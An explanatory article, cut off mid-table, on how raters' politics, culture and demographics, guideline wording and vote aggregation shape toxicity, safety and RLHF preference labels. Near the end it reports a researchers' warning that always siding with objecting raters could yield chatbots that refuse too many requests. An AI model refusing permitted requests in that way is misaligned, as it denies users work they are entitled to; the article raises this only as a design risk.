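# How raters' identities and guideline wording put values into AI training labels

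## How a human judgment becomes a training label

A training label is a recorded judgment about a piece of data, which an AI system uses to learn to make similar judgments. For example, a person marks a comment as "toxic" or picks the better of two chatbot answers. Developers collect very large numbers of these judgments from paid workers and, increasingly, from language models. Researchers call the people annotators, labelers or raters. The people who label a dataset are its rater pool, and the written instructions they follow are its guidelines.

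A toxicity label records whether a text is abusive or uncivil, and websites moderate comments with classifiers trained on such labels. A harm label, often called a safety label, usually records whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, for example because it gives dangerous advice or endorses bigotry. A preference label records which of two or more responses a rater judged better, and "better" may cover accuracy, tone, length and morals at once.

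Most of these judgments have no answer key. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that if the correct labels already existed, nobody would need to collect any. The labels therefore depend on who the raters are and what instructions they follow, and developers disclose these facts unevenly. Transparency means that outsiders can find out both. Accountability means that someone must explain and justify the choice of raters and instructions to a body that can judge it and impose consequences.

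### From a comment to a classifier

Civil Comments, a company that hosted discussions on news sites, closed in 2017 and made its archive of about 1.8 million comments public. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that builds tools against online abuse, had raters score the comments for toxicity. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) lists as an example a comment containing the sentence "Who would read a book by a woman". Quite a few decisions went into the comment's listed score, which is 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1.

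Someone first has to choose the items for raters to label. The archive holds only what people wrote on one platform, and later users narrowed it further. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) used 25,500 of the comments, two thirds of them chosen because they mentioned LGBTQ or African American people. To spare the raters, the researchers used an existing toxicity classifier to control how much toxic material the sample held, so the judgments built into an earlier model helped determine which comments people rated. The size of an item can also affect the labels. One researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues had worked on marking gender stereotypes about women in trial transcripts. The team enlarged the unit of text because raters then agreed more often. As a result, a remark about a woman wanting sex, made three times in one exchange, counted only once, though repetition is part of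 how such remarks affect a listener.

Someone then writes the guideline that raters follow. Jigsaw's Perspective API is a free service that has scored text for toxicity since 2017. Its public definition, in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, counts a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make someone leave the conversation. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found that the raters' scheme joined these two conditions with "or", although the public definition requires both. Under the raters' scheme, a rude correction that would drive nobody away is toxic, and so is a polite remark that would make someone leave, but neither meets the public definition. Hartmann and colleagues also doubt the premise that toxicity makes people leave, citing an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media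 feeds reduced the time people spent there.

Developers decide whose judgment counts when they recruit raters, and they differ on what raters are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles: raters may extend the developer's own judgment to cases its staff have no time for, supply evidence about facts or community opinion, or hold some authority of their own as representatives of the public. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning models to their own preferences, and they screened applicants for agreement with their own judgments. Such screening makes sense if raters stand in for the staff, but it defeats the purpose if they are supposed to represent the public. The same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Coyne worries about "responsibility laundering", in which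 a company presents its raters as independent while keeping the decisions for itself, so that blame for a bad output appears to pass partly to the raters.

Jigsaw showed each comment to about ten raters, and some comments to more than a hundred, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023). Raters could choose "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". Some raters don't answer such questions freely. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes raters in insecure work who give the answer they think the client wants, because an unusual answer can cost them money.

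Aggregation then turns several raters' judgments into one label. The toxicity score is the share of raters who chose "toxic" or "very toxic", so a comment that five of six raters call toxic scores 0.83. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) describes a coding that counts "hard to say" as not toxic. Researchers who want a yes-or-no label then pick a cut-off, which was 0.5 in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*. If four of ten raters say "toxic", three say "not toxic" and three say "hard to say", the score is 0.4 and the comment goes into the training set as non-toxic. Leaving out the undecided raters raises the score to four sevenths, or 0.57, and the comment goes in as toxic. Both conventions are defensible, but the one in use makes a non-toxic label more likely when raters are undecided.

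In the final step, training, a classifier adjusts its internal parameters until its predictions match the labels. It then applies what it has learned to text that no rater ever saw. One such classifier, Jigsaw's Perspective API, handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Among the papers that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 29 used it to filter the text on which language models train and 61 used it to evaluate such models. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Because Jigsaw did not document who the raters were or how they worked, outsiders could measure such biases but could not trace them to the raters, the guideline or the choice of comments. The service ends on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but the models that other developers trained on text it had filtered will remain.

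### What a majority vote does to a divided pool

Many datasets keep only the majority's verdict. Take a hypothetical post that 70% of group A and 30% of group B would call toxic. If A makes up 80% of the rater pool, the chance that a randomly drawn rater says "toxic" is

p = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

If three raters are drawn independently and the majority decides, the label is "toxic" when all three choose it, which has probability p³, or when exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The total probability is 3p² − 2p³, or about 68%. If A makes up only 20% of the pool, p falls to 0.38 and the chance of a "toxic" label falls to 32%. This drop comes entirely from recruiting a smaller share of raters from A, since the post, the guideline and the opinions within each group stay the same.

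Hiring more raters per post looks like the obvious remedy. It makes the result more one-sided.

| Raters per post | Chance of "toxic" if A is 80% of the pool | Chance of "toxic" if A is 20% of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 3 | 68% | 32% |
| 5 | 72% | 28% |
| 11 | 80% | 20% |
| 101 | 99% | 1% |

The arithmetic is that of Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from the eighteenth century. If a question has a right answer and each juror is more likely than not to find it, a larger jury's majority is more likely to be right. This supports adding raters when the question is whether a photograph shows a tree. When two groups differ over what counts as an insult, adding raters removes the effect of who happens to be picked, and the label then depends almost entirely on the composition of the pool. If the label recorded the share of raters who gave the majority answer instead of only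 the answer itself, it would settle near 0.62, and anyone who used it could see that the pool was divided.

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) analyzed eight labeling tasks and found that on many of them, a sizable proportion of raters agreed poorly with the majority label. Some of those raters may have been careless, but agreement also varied between demographic groups, which one would not expect from carelessness alone. Most datasets include only the aggregated label.

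### Preference labels and reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model first learns to predict text, so it can reproduce both good and bad writing. Developers then steer it, most often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare responses to the same prompt, and their choices become preference labels. A second model, the reward model, learns from these labels to predict which responses raters would prefer and scores responses accordingly. The developer then trains the main model to produce higher-scoring responses. Newer methods skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the preference labels. Lambert (2025) calls these methods direct alignment algorithms in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

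Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the mathematics. The usual reward model assumes that the probability of a rater preferring response y to response z depends only on the difference between their scores r(y) and r(z):

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

The formula has no term for the rater. If 62% of raters prefer y because group A, which favors y, makes up most of the pool, the model learns a score gap of about 0.49. It would learn the same gap from raters who all favor y but choose the other response by mistake 38% of the time.

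Training can then widen the gap. The developer rewards the main model for high scores and penalizes it for drifting from its starting point, and a setting β controls how much the scores count relative to the penalty. In the idealized solution, each response's original probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is its score. Suppose the model at first produces y and z equally often. With β at 1, it ends up producing y 1.6 times as often as z, which matches the odds among the raters. With β at 10, the odds are about 134 to 1, so the model almost never produces z, even though 38% of raters preferred it.

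When there are more than two candidate responses, the training method also acts as a voting rule. Given unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, the scores rank responses by their Borda count, the average share of raters who prefer a response to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. Answer X beats each rival by 60 to 40, so it averages 60%. Answer Y gets only 40% against X but 100% against Z, so it averages 70%, and the reward model ranks it first even though most raters prefer X. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers instead reduce each comparison to its majority winner before training. Responses are then ranked by how many rivals they beat, so X comes first.

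So a step that looks like data cleaning determines whether the compromise answer or the larger bloc's favorite wins. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved the Borda result for RLHF and traced it to pooling raters' data anonymously. The paper also points out that raters who understood the rule could gain by misreporting their preferences.

### Error, ambiguity and value disagreement

Raters can disagree because one of them made an error, because the guideline is ambiguous, or because they hold different values. Suppose a post quotes a slur in order to condemn it, and two of three raters call it toxic. The third may have skimmed the post and missed the slur, an error that better training or a second look would correct. Or the guideline may forbid slurs but not cover quotation, in which case someone should rewrite it. The third rater may also have read the post carefully, understood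 the rule, and decided that condemning the slur justifies the offense of repeating it. Retraining that rater would only conceal a disagreement about values.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for causes of disagreement in 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. Some raters marked harmless replies unsafe because the user had been offensive, although the task was to judge the reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the guideline did not clearly cover. On an exchange about tea for a cough, most college-educated raters said "unsafe" and most of those with less schooling said "safe". That difference alone does not establish a clash of values, and the researchers claim no causal link. They also concede that ambiguity in a guideline cannot be fully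 separated from differences in values. For example, a developer who clarifies a rule that asks for "a sense of brotherhood" has to choose somebody's idea of what that means.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, re-examined two preference datasets and found that raters diverged on 39% of the response pairs in one and 24% in the other. They attributed most of these disagreements to underspecified prompts or to differences in taste over matters such as length and format, and a minority to errors in the responses. The findings count against treating disagreement as noise, but they are weak evidence of deep moral division because much of the disagreement has little to do with morality. The original release of one dataset left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so its users could not have noticed how much raters disagreed.

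*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) similarly found that ambiguous items were roughly nine times more likely to receive a label that differed from the consensus, yet raters were less likely to regard their own labels on those items as mistakes. The ninefold figure is partly circular because the study inferred ambiguity from the raters' answers.

In the example of the quoted slur, the dataset records "toxic" whatever the third rater's reason was. Publishing the separate votes would show that the third rater disagreed, but not why. One inexpensive test is to ask the same person again some weeks later, because people usually repeat an answer they believe in and often don't repeat a mistake. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found only 56 reports of such a check among the more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. Most teams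 instead measure agreement between raters, which can't reveal that all the raters misread a rule in the same way. Some managers have also taken low agreement as a sign of carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of raters, when the instructions or the items were more likely at fault.

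## Politics and racial attitudes in American ratings of toxic posts

Researchers can rarely tell from labels alone whether raters disagree because they hold different values, so Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) also measured raters' values in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They asked American raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, how offensive and how racist social media posts seemed, without defining either word. The raters also answered questions about their politics and beliefs. According to the paper's abstract, conservative raters and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, as toxic. The evidence is fairly strong for anti-Black language but thinner and harder to interpret for African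 American English.

### Fifteen posts and 641 raters

In the controlled study, 641 people each rated the same 15 posts. Five were anti-Black but contained no swearing. One writer admits to disliking Black doctors, and another asks why there is no white history month. Five were in African American English, with no swearing and no hostility to Black people. The other five, such as a complaint about mosquito bites, contained swearwords but attacked no group. Keeping the types separate let the researchers tell a reaction to dialect from a reaction to swearing.

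After rating the posts, people filled in seven attitude scales, most from earlier psychological research. The table shows how each scale, and conservatism, correlated with the ratings. Correlations run from −1 to 1. The square of each correlation, in brackets, is the share of the variance in the ratings that a straight-line relationship with the scale accounts for. A dash means the researchers reported no significant association.

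| Measure | What a high scorer believes or values | Anti-Black posts: how racist? | African American English: how racist? | Swearing: how offensive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | Discrimination is over, and minorities get more than they deserve | −0.574 (33%) | 0.089 (0.8%) | – |
| Harm of hate speech | Offensive language frightens minorities and encourages discrimination | 0.528 (28%) | – | – |
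| Free offensive speech | Free speech matters more than people's feelings | −0.467 (22%) | – | – |
| Altruism | Social justice and equality | 0.441 (19%) | – | – |
| Empathy | Seeing others' point of view and sharing their feelings | 0.286 (8%) | – | – |
| Traditionalism | Obedience, self-restraint, respect for elders and customs | −0.237 (6%) | – | 0.252 (6%) |
| Language purism | There is a proper English, and people should use it | −0.167 (3%) | – | 0.106 (1%) |
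| Conservatism | Conservative rather than liberal politics | −0.441 (19%) | 0.076 (0.6%) | 0.171 (3%) |

Raters' racist beliefs account for a third of the variance in how racist they found the anti-Black posts, and conservatism accounts for about a fifth. The shares for all the scales add up to well over 100% because raters' scores on different scales are correlated. The shares are also based on each rater's average over five posts, which reduces some of the random variation in single answers, so attitudes would probably account for less of the variation on any one post. The altruism scale's name is slightly misleading. Its two items concern social justice and equality, so the correlation of 0.441 does not show that selfless people are better at noticing racism.

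Raters' race mattered much less than their attitudes. On average, Black raters scored the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white raters scored them 3.59, a difference that accounts for about 1% of the variance. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts. If a developer disclosed its raters' race but not their beliefs, outsiders would learn little about what shaped ratings like these.

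Raters differed little on the dialect posts. The correlation with conservatism, 0.076, fell just short of significance. None of the scales predicted how offensive raters found these posts, and Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found them. Liberal raters found the dialect posts slightly more racist than the swearing posts, while conservative raters did not, which is some evidence against the paper's abstract.

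Conservative raters were more lenient than liberals on anti-Black posts and stricter on swearing. A developer can correct for a rater who is strict about everything by subtracting that rater's average score. This correction would not remove the difference between conservatives and liberals, because its direction depends on the post.

### The same question in an ordinary labeling job

The researchers then imitated a typical labeling job, in which a few raters see each of many posts. They drew 571 posts from existing datasets and assigned each to two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters from a pool of 173 people. Software identified the posts in African American English. This time, posts could combine dialect or anti-Black content with swearing and slurs, and raters answered only one question about each attitude.

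Political differences over dialect were larger in this study than in the controlled one. Conservative raters found the posts in African American English both more offensive (a regression coefficient of 0.143) and more racist (0.206). These coefficients can't be squared to give shares of variance, as correlations can. The difference was largest (0.465) on posts containing a form of the n-word that some Black speakers have reclaimed. Part of the political effect may therefore be a reaction to slurs, which the controlled study had left out. Raters who think nobody should write the word would mark such a post as racist, and so would raters who dislike the way Black people talk.

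On anti-Black posts, raters with racist beliefs again gave lower ratings for offensiveness (−0.131) and racism (−0.185), but conservatism had no significant effect. Only 113 of the 571 posts were anti-Black, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of conservatism.

The abstract claims more than these tables support. It reports that conservatives and people with racist beliefs both rate anti-Black posts more leniently and African American English more severely. Of these four links, only the one between racist beliefs and leniency toward anti-Black posts is significant in both studies. Conservatives' leniency toward such posts appears only in the controlled study. The claim that people with racist beliefs rate African American English as more toxic relies on the correlation of 0.089 and on a coefficient for offensiveness (0.133) that is not significant at the usual 5% level.

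### Whose ratings did Perspective resemble?

Sap and colleagues also tested whether a working classifier, Perspective API, agreed more with some raters than with others. They obtained its toxicity scores for the 571 posts in October 2021, split the raters at the average of each attitude scale, and correlated the scores with each group's ratings. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of raters who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of raters who scored low. The p-value for the difference was 0.056, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in 18 if there were no real difference.

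This was also one of 80 comparisons, 20 of which passed the paper's lenient threshold of p < 0.1. Chance alone would produce about eight. Perspective therefore probably did match some raters better than others, but any single comparison that barely passed is weak evidence. Perspective also scores toxicity, not racism, and when the researchers used ratings of offensiveness for the same anti-Black posts, the two halves did not differ significantly.

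The researchers suggest that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts much as raters with racist beliefs do. A correlation cannot establish this, because it would stay the same if every score were ten points lower. The gap could also arise if people who reject racist beliefs gave nearly all the anti-Black posts high ratings, because their ratings would then vary too little to correlate strongly with anything. The researchers call the test a pilot study.

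Nobody can repeat the study on the same model, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without labeling the versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a check in which rescoring one benchmark moved about 10,000 texts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February 2026, ahead of the shutdown at the end of the year. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million text snippets and asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and annotation guidelines. Researchers can still use the archive to measure whether the scores favor certain raters' views, but they can't use it to determine why.

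### Prejudice or conservative policy views?

The largest correlation in the controlled study depends on the Modern Racism Scale, which John McConahay published in 1986. Psychologists have long disputed whether agreeing with its items shows prejudice or conservative views about race policy. Someone might agree that discrimination is no longer a problem because they think civil rights laws have worked, or call minorities too demanding because they oppose affirmative action. Policy views less naturally explain why someone would agree that the government and news media show minorities more respect than they deserve.

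Among the 641 raters, the scale correlated at 0.703 with conservatism, so the two share about half their variance. The published correlations allow a rough check on whether the scale adds anything. A partial correlation estimates how closely two quantities go together among people who are alike on a third. For racist beliefs and racism ratings of anti-Black posts, holding conservatism fixed, it is

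(−0.574 − 0.703 × (−0.441)) / √((1 − 0.703²)(1 − 0.441²)) ≈ −0.41.

When racist beliefs are held fixed instead, the partial correlation for conservatism is only about −0.06, so politics made almost no difference among raters with the same score on the scale. Raters who agreed more with the scale still saw less racism in the posts than equally conservative raters who agreed with it less.

This counts against the view that the scale is just another measure of conservatism. It doesn't settle the dispute, because a single liberal-to-conservative measure only roughly predicts what people think about race policy, and the scale may measure those opinions rather than prejudice. The scale's items also resemble the posts. A person who thinks minorities are too demanding has little reason to find a request for a white history month racist, whatever the motive behind the opinion. Raters answered the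 scale after judging the posts, so some may have tried to make their answers consistent with their ratings.

Support for free speech is just as hard to interpret. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) describes an experiment by Roussos and Dovidio in which people with more anti-Black prejudice tended to defend hate speech against Black people as free speech. People with little prejudice also applied the principle unevenly, giving hate speech less protection when the target was Black than when the target was white. In the 571-post study, raters who valued the freedom to use offensive speech rated posts in African American English as more racist (coefficient 0.217). If they were simply more tolerant of offensive language, one would expect lower ratings.

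The dispute matters most when a developer decides which raters to exclude. Few people would object to dropping raters for prejudice against the people a post attacks, but dropping them for their views on affirmative action is a political choice. Sap and colleagues cite three hate speech datasets whose creators chose raters for their liberal ideology.

### Stereotypes about the people a post mentions

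The figures in *Annotators with Attitudes* would change with other posts and other raters. Hundreds of people rated the controlled set, but it contains only five posts of each type, which the researchers picked by hand after three student assistants had agreed on the category. Another five anti-Black posts might divide raters more, or hardly at all. The sample was 59% liberal and 29% conservative. Most raters scored low on racist beliefs, which tends to weaken correlations, but some recruitment notices mentioned free speech or hate speech and may have attracted people with unusually firm opinions. Many labeling jobs give raters a definition, but this study did not, and Sap and colleagues concede that detailed definitions could reduce the variation.

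*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021) used a more balanced sample of 857 American adults, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans. Everyone read a definition of hate speech as language meant to attack a group's dignity by inciting violence or hatred. The main analysis excluded anyone who then mislabeled obvious test items. The raters judged 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each of eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants, women and liberals. They also rated a typical member of each group for friendliness, helpfulness, violence and intelligence. The researchers averaged the first three into a "warmth" score and used intelligence alone as "competence".

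Raters applied the hate label 3.0% more often for each extra point of competence they gave a group on an eight-point scale, or about 23% more often from the bottom of the scale to the top. This modest effect shows that beliefs can still affect labels when everyone has read the same definition. Raters' scores for a group's warmth had no significant effect. The researchers chose posts on which earlier raters had disagreed, so the competence effect may be smaller on clearer ones.

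Davani and colleagues then looked at 27,665 Gab posts labeled by 18 trained research assistants and found the opposite association. Posts about groups that English text associates with competence were less likely to get a hate label. They suggest that trained raters concentrate on groups that are common targets of hate. But this analysis compared posts rather than raters. People may write more hateful things about groups they hold in contempt, which would produce the same pattern in the labels even if the raters had no stereotypes.

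The researchers also trained a classifier on those labels. It made more errors on posts about groups stereotyped as cold and incompetent, both flagging harmless posts and missing hateful ones. In the tests, it wrongly flagged every harmless post that mentioned bisexuals, but only 3% of those that mentioned Buddhists. The measure of stereotypes came from a language model trained on Wikipedia, not from the research assistants, so here too the study cannot show that the assistants' beliefs caused the errors.

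### Raters who share the target's identity

Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, tested whether people are quicker to notice hate against their own group. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which has 135,556 labels from 8,472 raters, and compared labels from members of a targeted group with other raters' labels for the same posts. The labels differed significantly for 16 of 29 identities, at the lenient level of p < 0.1. Members saw more hate in ten cases and less in six. Most of the differences were mild. When members and other raters disagreed, usually no more than five in eight of the disagreements went in the same direction.

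In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but rated posts about Asians as less toxic than Asian raters did. The paper suggests that outsiders overestimate harm to groups about which Americans have become more sensitive. Calling this an overestimate assumes that members' ratings are correct, which is a defensible choice about whose judgment counts. A developer who recruits more raters from a targeted group cannot assume that more posts will be labeled toxic.

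Average ratings can also hide such differences. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) reports almost identical average hate scores from white and non-white raters in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, 0.07 and 0.03, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. The corpus's scoring method adjusts for how severe each rater is, which accounts for some of that similarity. The paper examines which kinds of wording lead each group to give higher scores.

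Giorgi and colleagues also compared every combination of rater trait and target trait, and 900 of 1,950 differed significantly. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analyzed part of the same corpus and found no rater trait that had a clear effect across all posts. The two studies' methods differ in how they treat individual raters. When all labels are pooled, two very strict raters who each labeled many posts can make a small group look strict. Maurer and colleagues used a multilevel model, which estimates each rater's severity separately, so a group difference has to stand out from the ordinary variation between individuals.

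They applied the same model to a dataset of 1,500 Reddit comments that recorded raters' politics. Again, no trait had a clear overall effect on the ratings, although earlier researchers had found demographic differences in that dataset. The effects that remained depended on the text. For example, older raters reacted more strongly than younger ones to hateful words. The model shrinks small and uncertain effects toward zero, so it may have missed modest group differences.

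### Later evidence on politics

The more recent studies reuse data or ideas from *Annotators with Attitudes* but do not repeat its experiments. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) reanalyzed the ratings from the 571-post study to see which traits explain why raters split into opposing camps on a post. Gender explained some of the splits but ethnicity did not, and they did not test politics in these ratings. In a much larger dataset of general social media comments, they found no significant effect for liberals or conservatives, though most comments had only five ratings, which makes a split hard to detect.

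This is compatible with the earlier findings. Most comments in a general collection have nothing to do with race, and Sap and colleagues found that conservatives were lenient about one kind of post and strict about others, so those differences can cancel out in a mixed collection.

The link between politics and ratings can also change direction with the topic. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US presidential election. Raters further to the right labeled posts "hate speech" slightly more often (a correlation of about 0.14). The guideline counted false statements that damage a person's reputation as hate speech, so raters could apply the label to attacks on politicians as well as minorities. There were only 34 raters, so a few unusual people could have produced the result.

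## Culture, demographics and individual difference in eight safety datasets

Most raters in the studies of politics and race lived in the United States, so those studies could not show whether people elsewhere would label the same posts differently. For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for datasets that could. They followed the citations of well-known safety datasets and searched the papers of major AI conferences. This produced 1,062 candidate records, but only eight datasets recorded both where the raters came from and demographic traits such as age and gender. In most of the eight, a rater's culture helped to predict safety ratings even after the researchers accounted for demographics, though most of the variation between raters remained unexplained.

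### What the raters judged

For *D3CODE*, the largest dataset, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries. Each person rated 40 English comments, including five attention checks, on a scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The comments came from Jigsaw's toxicity datasets. Half were a random selection weighted toward comments that had divided Jigsaw's raters, and most of the others mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated every comment. All the raters said they read and wrote English well, so they may be more alike than the populations of their countries are.

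*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Raters answered detailed questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a "yes" to any of them counted as a reason to label the conversation unsafe. The label can therefore mean that the chatbot gave dangerous advice or that it promoted a brand. In one part of the dataset, which Oesterling and colleagues studied, only American raters judged the 350 conversations. In the other part, which Saakyan and colleagues used, people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations.

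In DIVE, 636 raters scored how harmful AI-generated images were to them. The raters lived in the United States or Britain but were born in 50 different countries. In PRISM, 1,303 people born in 69 countries scored the safety of chatbots in their own conversations. In CREHate, 1,039 people from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States marked 1,580 posts as hateful or not. The other three datasets cover hate speech (NLPositionality), stereotypes in AI-generated images (CulturalFrames) and how upsetting people find various kinds of harmful content (Severity). None of the eight datasets has raters balanced on both culture and the full set of demographic traits.

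### Cultural zones

Saakyan and colleagues defined culture using the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their values for decades. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found that two dimensions account for more than 70% of the variation in answers between countries. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of minorities and a say in public decisions. Countries with similar values and histories form a cultural zone. The zones do not always follow geography; for example, the Philippines belongs to the "Latin America" zone.

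The researchers assigned each rater to a zone by country. When they had a choice, they used the country of birth or longest residence, because a recent immigrant may not share the values of the new country. The datasets' creators had not asked raters which culture they identified with, so an atheist in Egypt counts as a member of the "African-Islamic" zone, whatever their own values.

### The multilevel model, term by term

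A strict rater who scores 35 comments provides 35 ratings but only one example of a person from that country. The researchers therefore used a multilevel model, as Maurer and colleagues did. The simplest version is

H_ij = β₀ + u_i + v_j + ε_ij.

Here H_ij is the rating that rater i gives item j, and β₀ is the overall average. The term u_i is how much stricter or more lenient rater i is than the average rater, and v_j is how much worse or milder item j seems than the average item. The residual ε_ij contains everything else, including careless mistakes and a rater's particular reaction to an item.

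The model treats the u_i as draws from a bell curve and estimates its variance, which measures how much raters differ in strictness. In D3CODE, ratings average 1.01 on a scale from 0 to 4. The variance is 0.43 between raters, 0.43 between comments and their topics, and 1.11 in the residual. Raters' consistent strictness or leniency accounts for about 22% of the total variance.

The researchers then added the raters' groups:

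H_ij = β₀ + β_D·D_i + β_C·C_i + u_i + v_j + ε_ij.

D_i is rater i's age group, gender and, where available, ethnicity, and C_i is the rater's cultural zone. Each coefficient in β_D and β_C is the average difference between one group and a reference group. For yes-or-no labels, the researchers used a logistic version, which predicts the odds of an "unsafe" label. A likelihood ratio test shows whether the added terms improve the fit by more than chance would.

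Adding cultural zone to a model with demographics significantly improved the fit in six of the eight datasets. The exceptions were NLPositionality, where 97% of raters came from a single zone, and DIVE, where ethnicity may already provide much of the same information as country of birth.

In CREHate, raters' zone had no significant effect on whether they called a post hateful until the model also included demographics. Black raters called fewer posts hateful than white raters did, while raters from Singapore and South Africa called more posts hateful than those from the other three countries. Many Black raters were probably South African, so these two tendencies would have partly canceled out when the model left out demographics.

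D3CODE was also the only dataset in which the effect of demographics clearly depended on culture. Across all its raters, women's and men's ratings differed by only 0.03 points, but women's ratings were 0.26 points higher than men's in the English-speaking zone and 0.28 points lower in the Confucian zone. The Confucian result may come from how raters were recruited, because the Chinese raters had an unusual age profile and gave much lower ratings than anyone else. The other datasets were smaller and did not balance age and gender within each zone, so similar reversals might have gone undetected.

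### How the 10% figure is computed

Saakyan and colleagues next estimated how many items a culturally narrow rater pool would label safe even though raters from another culture found them unsafe. Most zones had too few raters per item for this, so the researchers sorted countries into four quadrants, such as traditional-survival and secular-self-expression. They call an item "culturally sensitive" if exactly one quadrant would judge it unsafe. A quadrant needs at least three votes on an item, and its voters cannot all share one gender or age group (or, in some datasets, one ethnicity).

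Suppose that k of a quadrant's n raters call an item unsafe. The calculation begins by treating every possible share θ of "unsafe" opinions in that quadrant as equally likely. The votes turn this into a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, which gives the probability H that θ is above one half. With three raters, H is 6% if nobody says "unsafe", 31% if one person does, 69% if two do and 94% if all three do. The score for quadrant q is

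S_q = H_q × the product of (1 − H_r) over every other quadrant r.

This score is the probability that a majority in quadrant q considers the item unsafe and no other quadrant's majority does. An item counts as culturally sensitive if its score exceeds 0.5. With only two quadrants of three raters each, if two raters in one quadrant say "unsafe" and none in the other do, the score is about 0.64, so the item counts.

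A clearer case is a D3CODE comment that expresses disgust at how long the Catholic Church is taking to "wise up". All five raters from the traditional-self-expression quadrant found it offensive, and none of the eight from the secular-self-expression quadrant did. The score from those votes alone is 0.98.

Between 11% and 14% of items met the criterion in DIVE, DICES, D3CODE and CREHate, and 3% did in Severity. The average over six datasets is 10.5%. The paper's conclusion describes this as 10% of unsafe items being missed, but the figure is a share of all items with enough votes, including those everyone considers safe.

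The figure depends heavily on the cut-off. If the score has to exceed 0.7, the average drops to 3.4%, partly because a split of two out of three against none out of three no longer counts. Such splits also arise by chance. If culture made no difference and every rater had an even chance of calling an item unsafe, two quadrants with three raters each would still meet the original criterion 22% of the time. If that chance were only 10%, the quadrants would meet it 4% of the time. Quadrants often have more than three raters, which makes chance splits less common except on evenly divided items, and D3CODE deliberately includes many divisive comments. One could estimate the number of chance splits by shuffling the raters among the quadrants and counting again.

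General strictness can produce the same pattern. In just over half of the culturally sensitive items, only the traditional-survival quadrant said "unsafe". In D3CODE, raters from that quadrant gave ratings 0.27 points higher overall than those from the secular-self-expression quadrant, and the calculation treats any rating above "not offensive at all" as unsafe. A slightly stricter group will therefore be alone in objecting to many borderline comments, even ones unrelated to its particular values.

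Recruiting the missing raters might not change the label either. Of the 13 people in the example about the Catholic Church, five found the comment offensive, so a majority vote would label it inoffensive whether or not those five were included. A developer could instead treat an item as unsafe whenever a majority in any quadrant rates it unsafe. Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with the group that objects could lead to censorship or to chatbots that refuse too many requests.

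### How much of the variation groups explain

If culture accounts for some raters' strictness, adding it to the model should reduce the variance left between raters. The table shows these reductions. "n.s." marks additions that did not significantly improve the fit.

| Dataset | Demographics alone | Cultural zone alone | Zone added to demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 8.9% | 2.6% | 0% (n.s.) |
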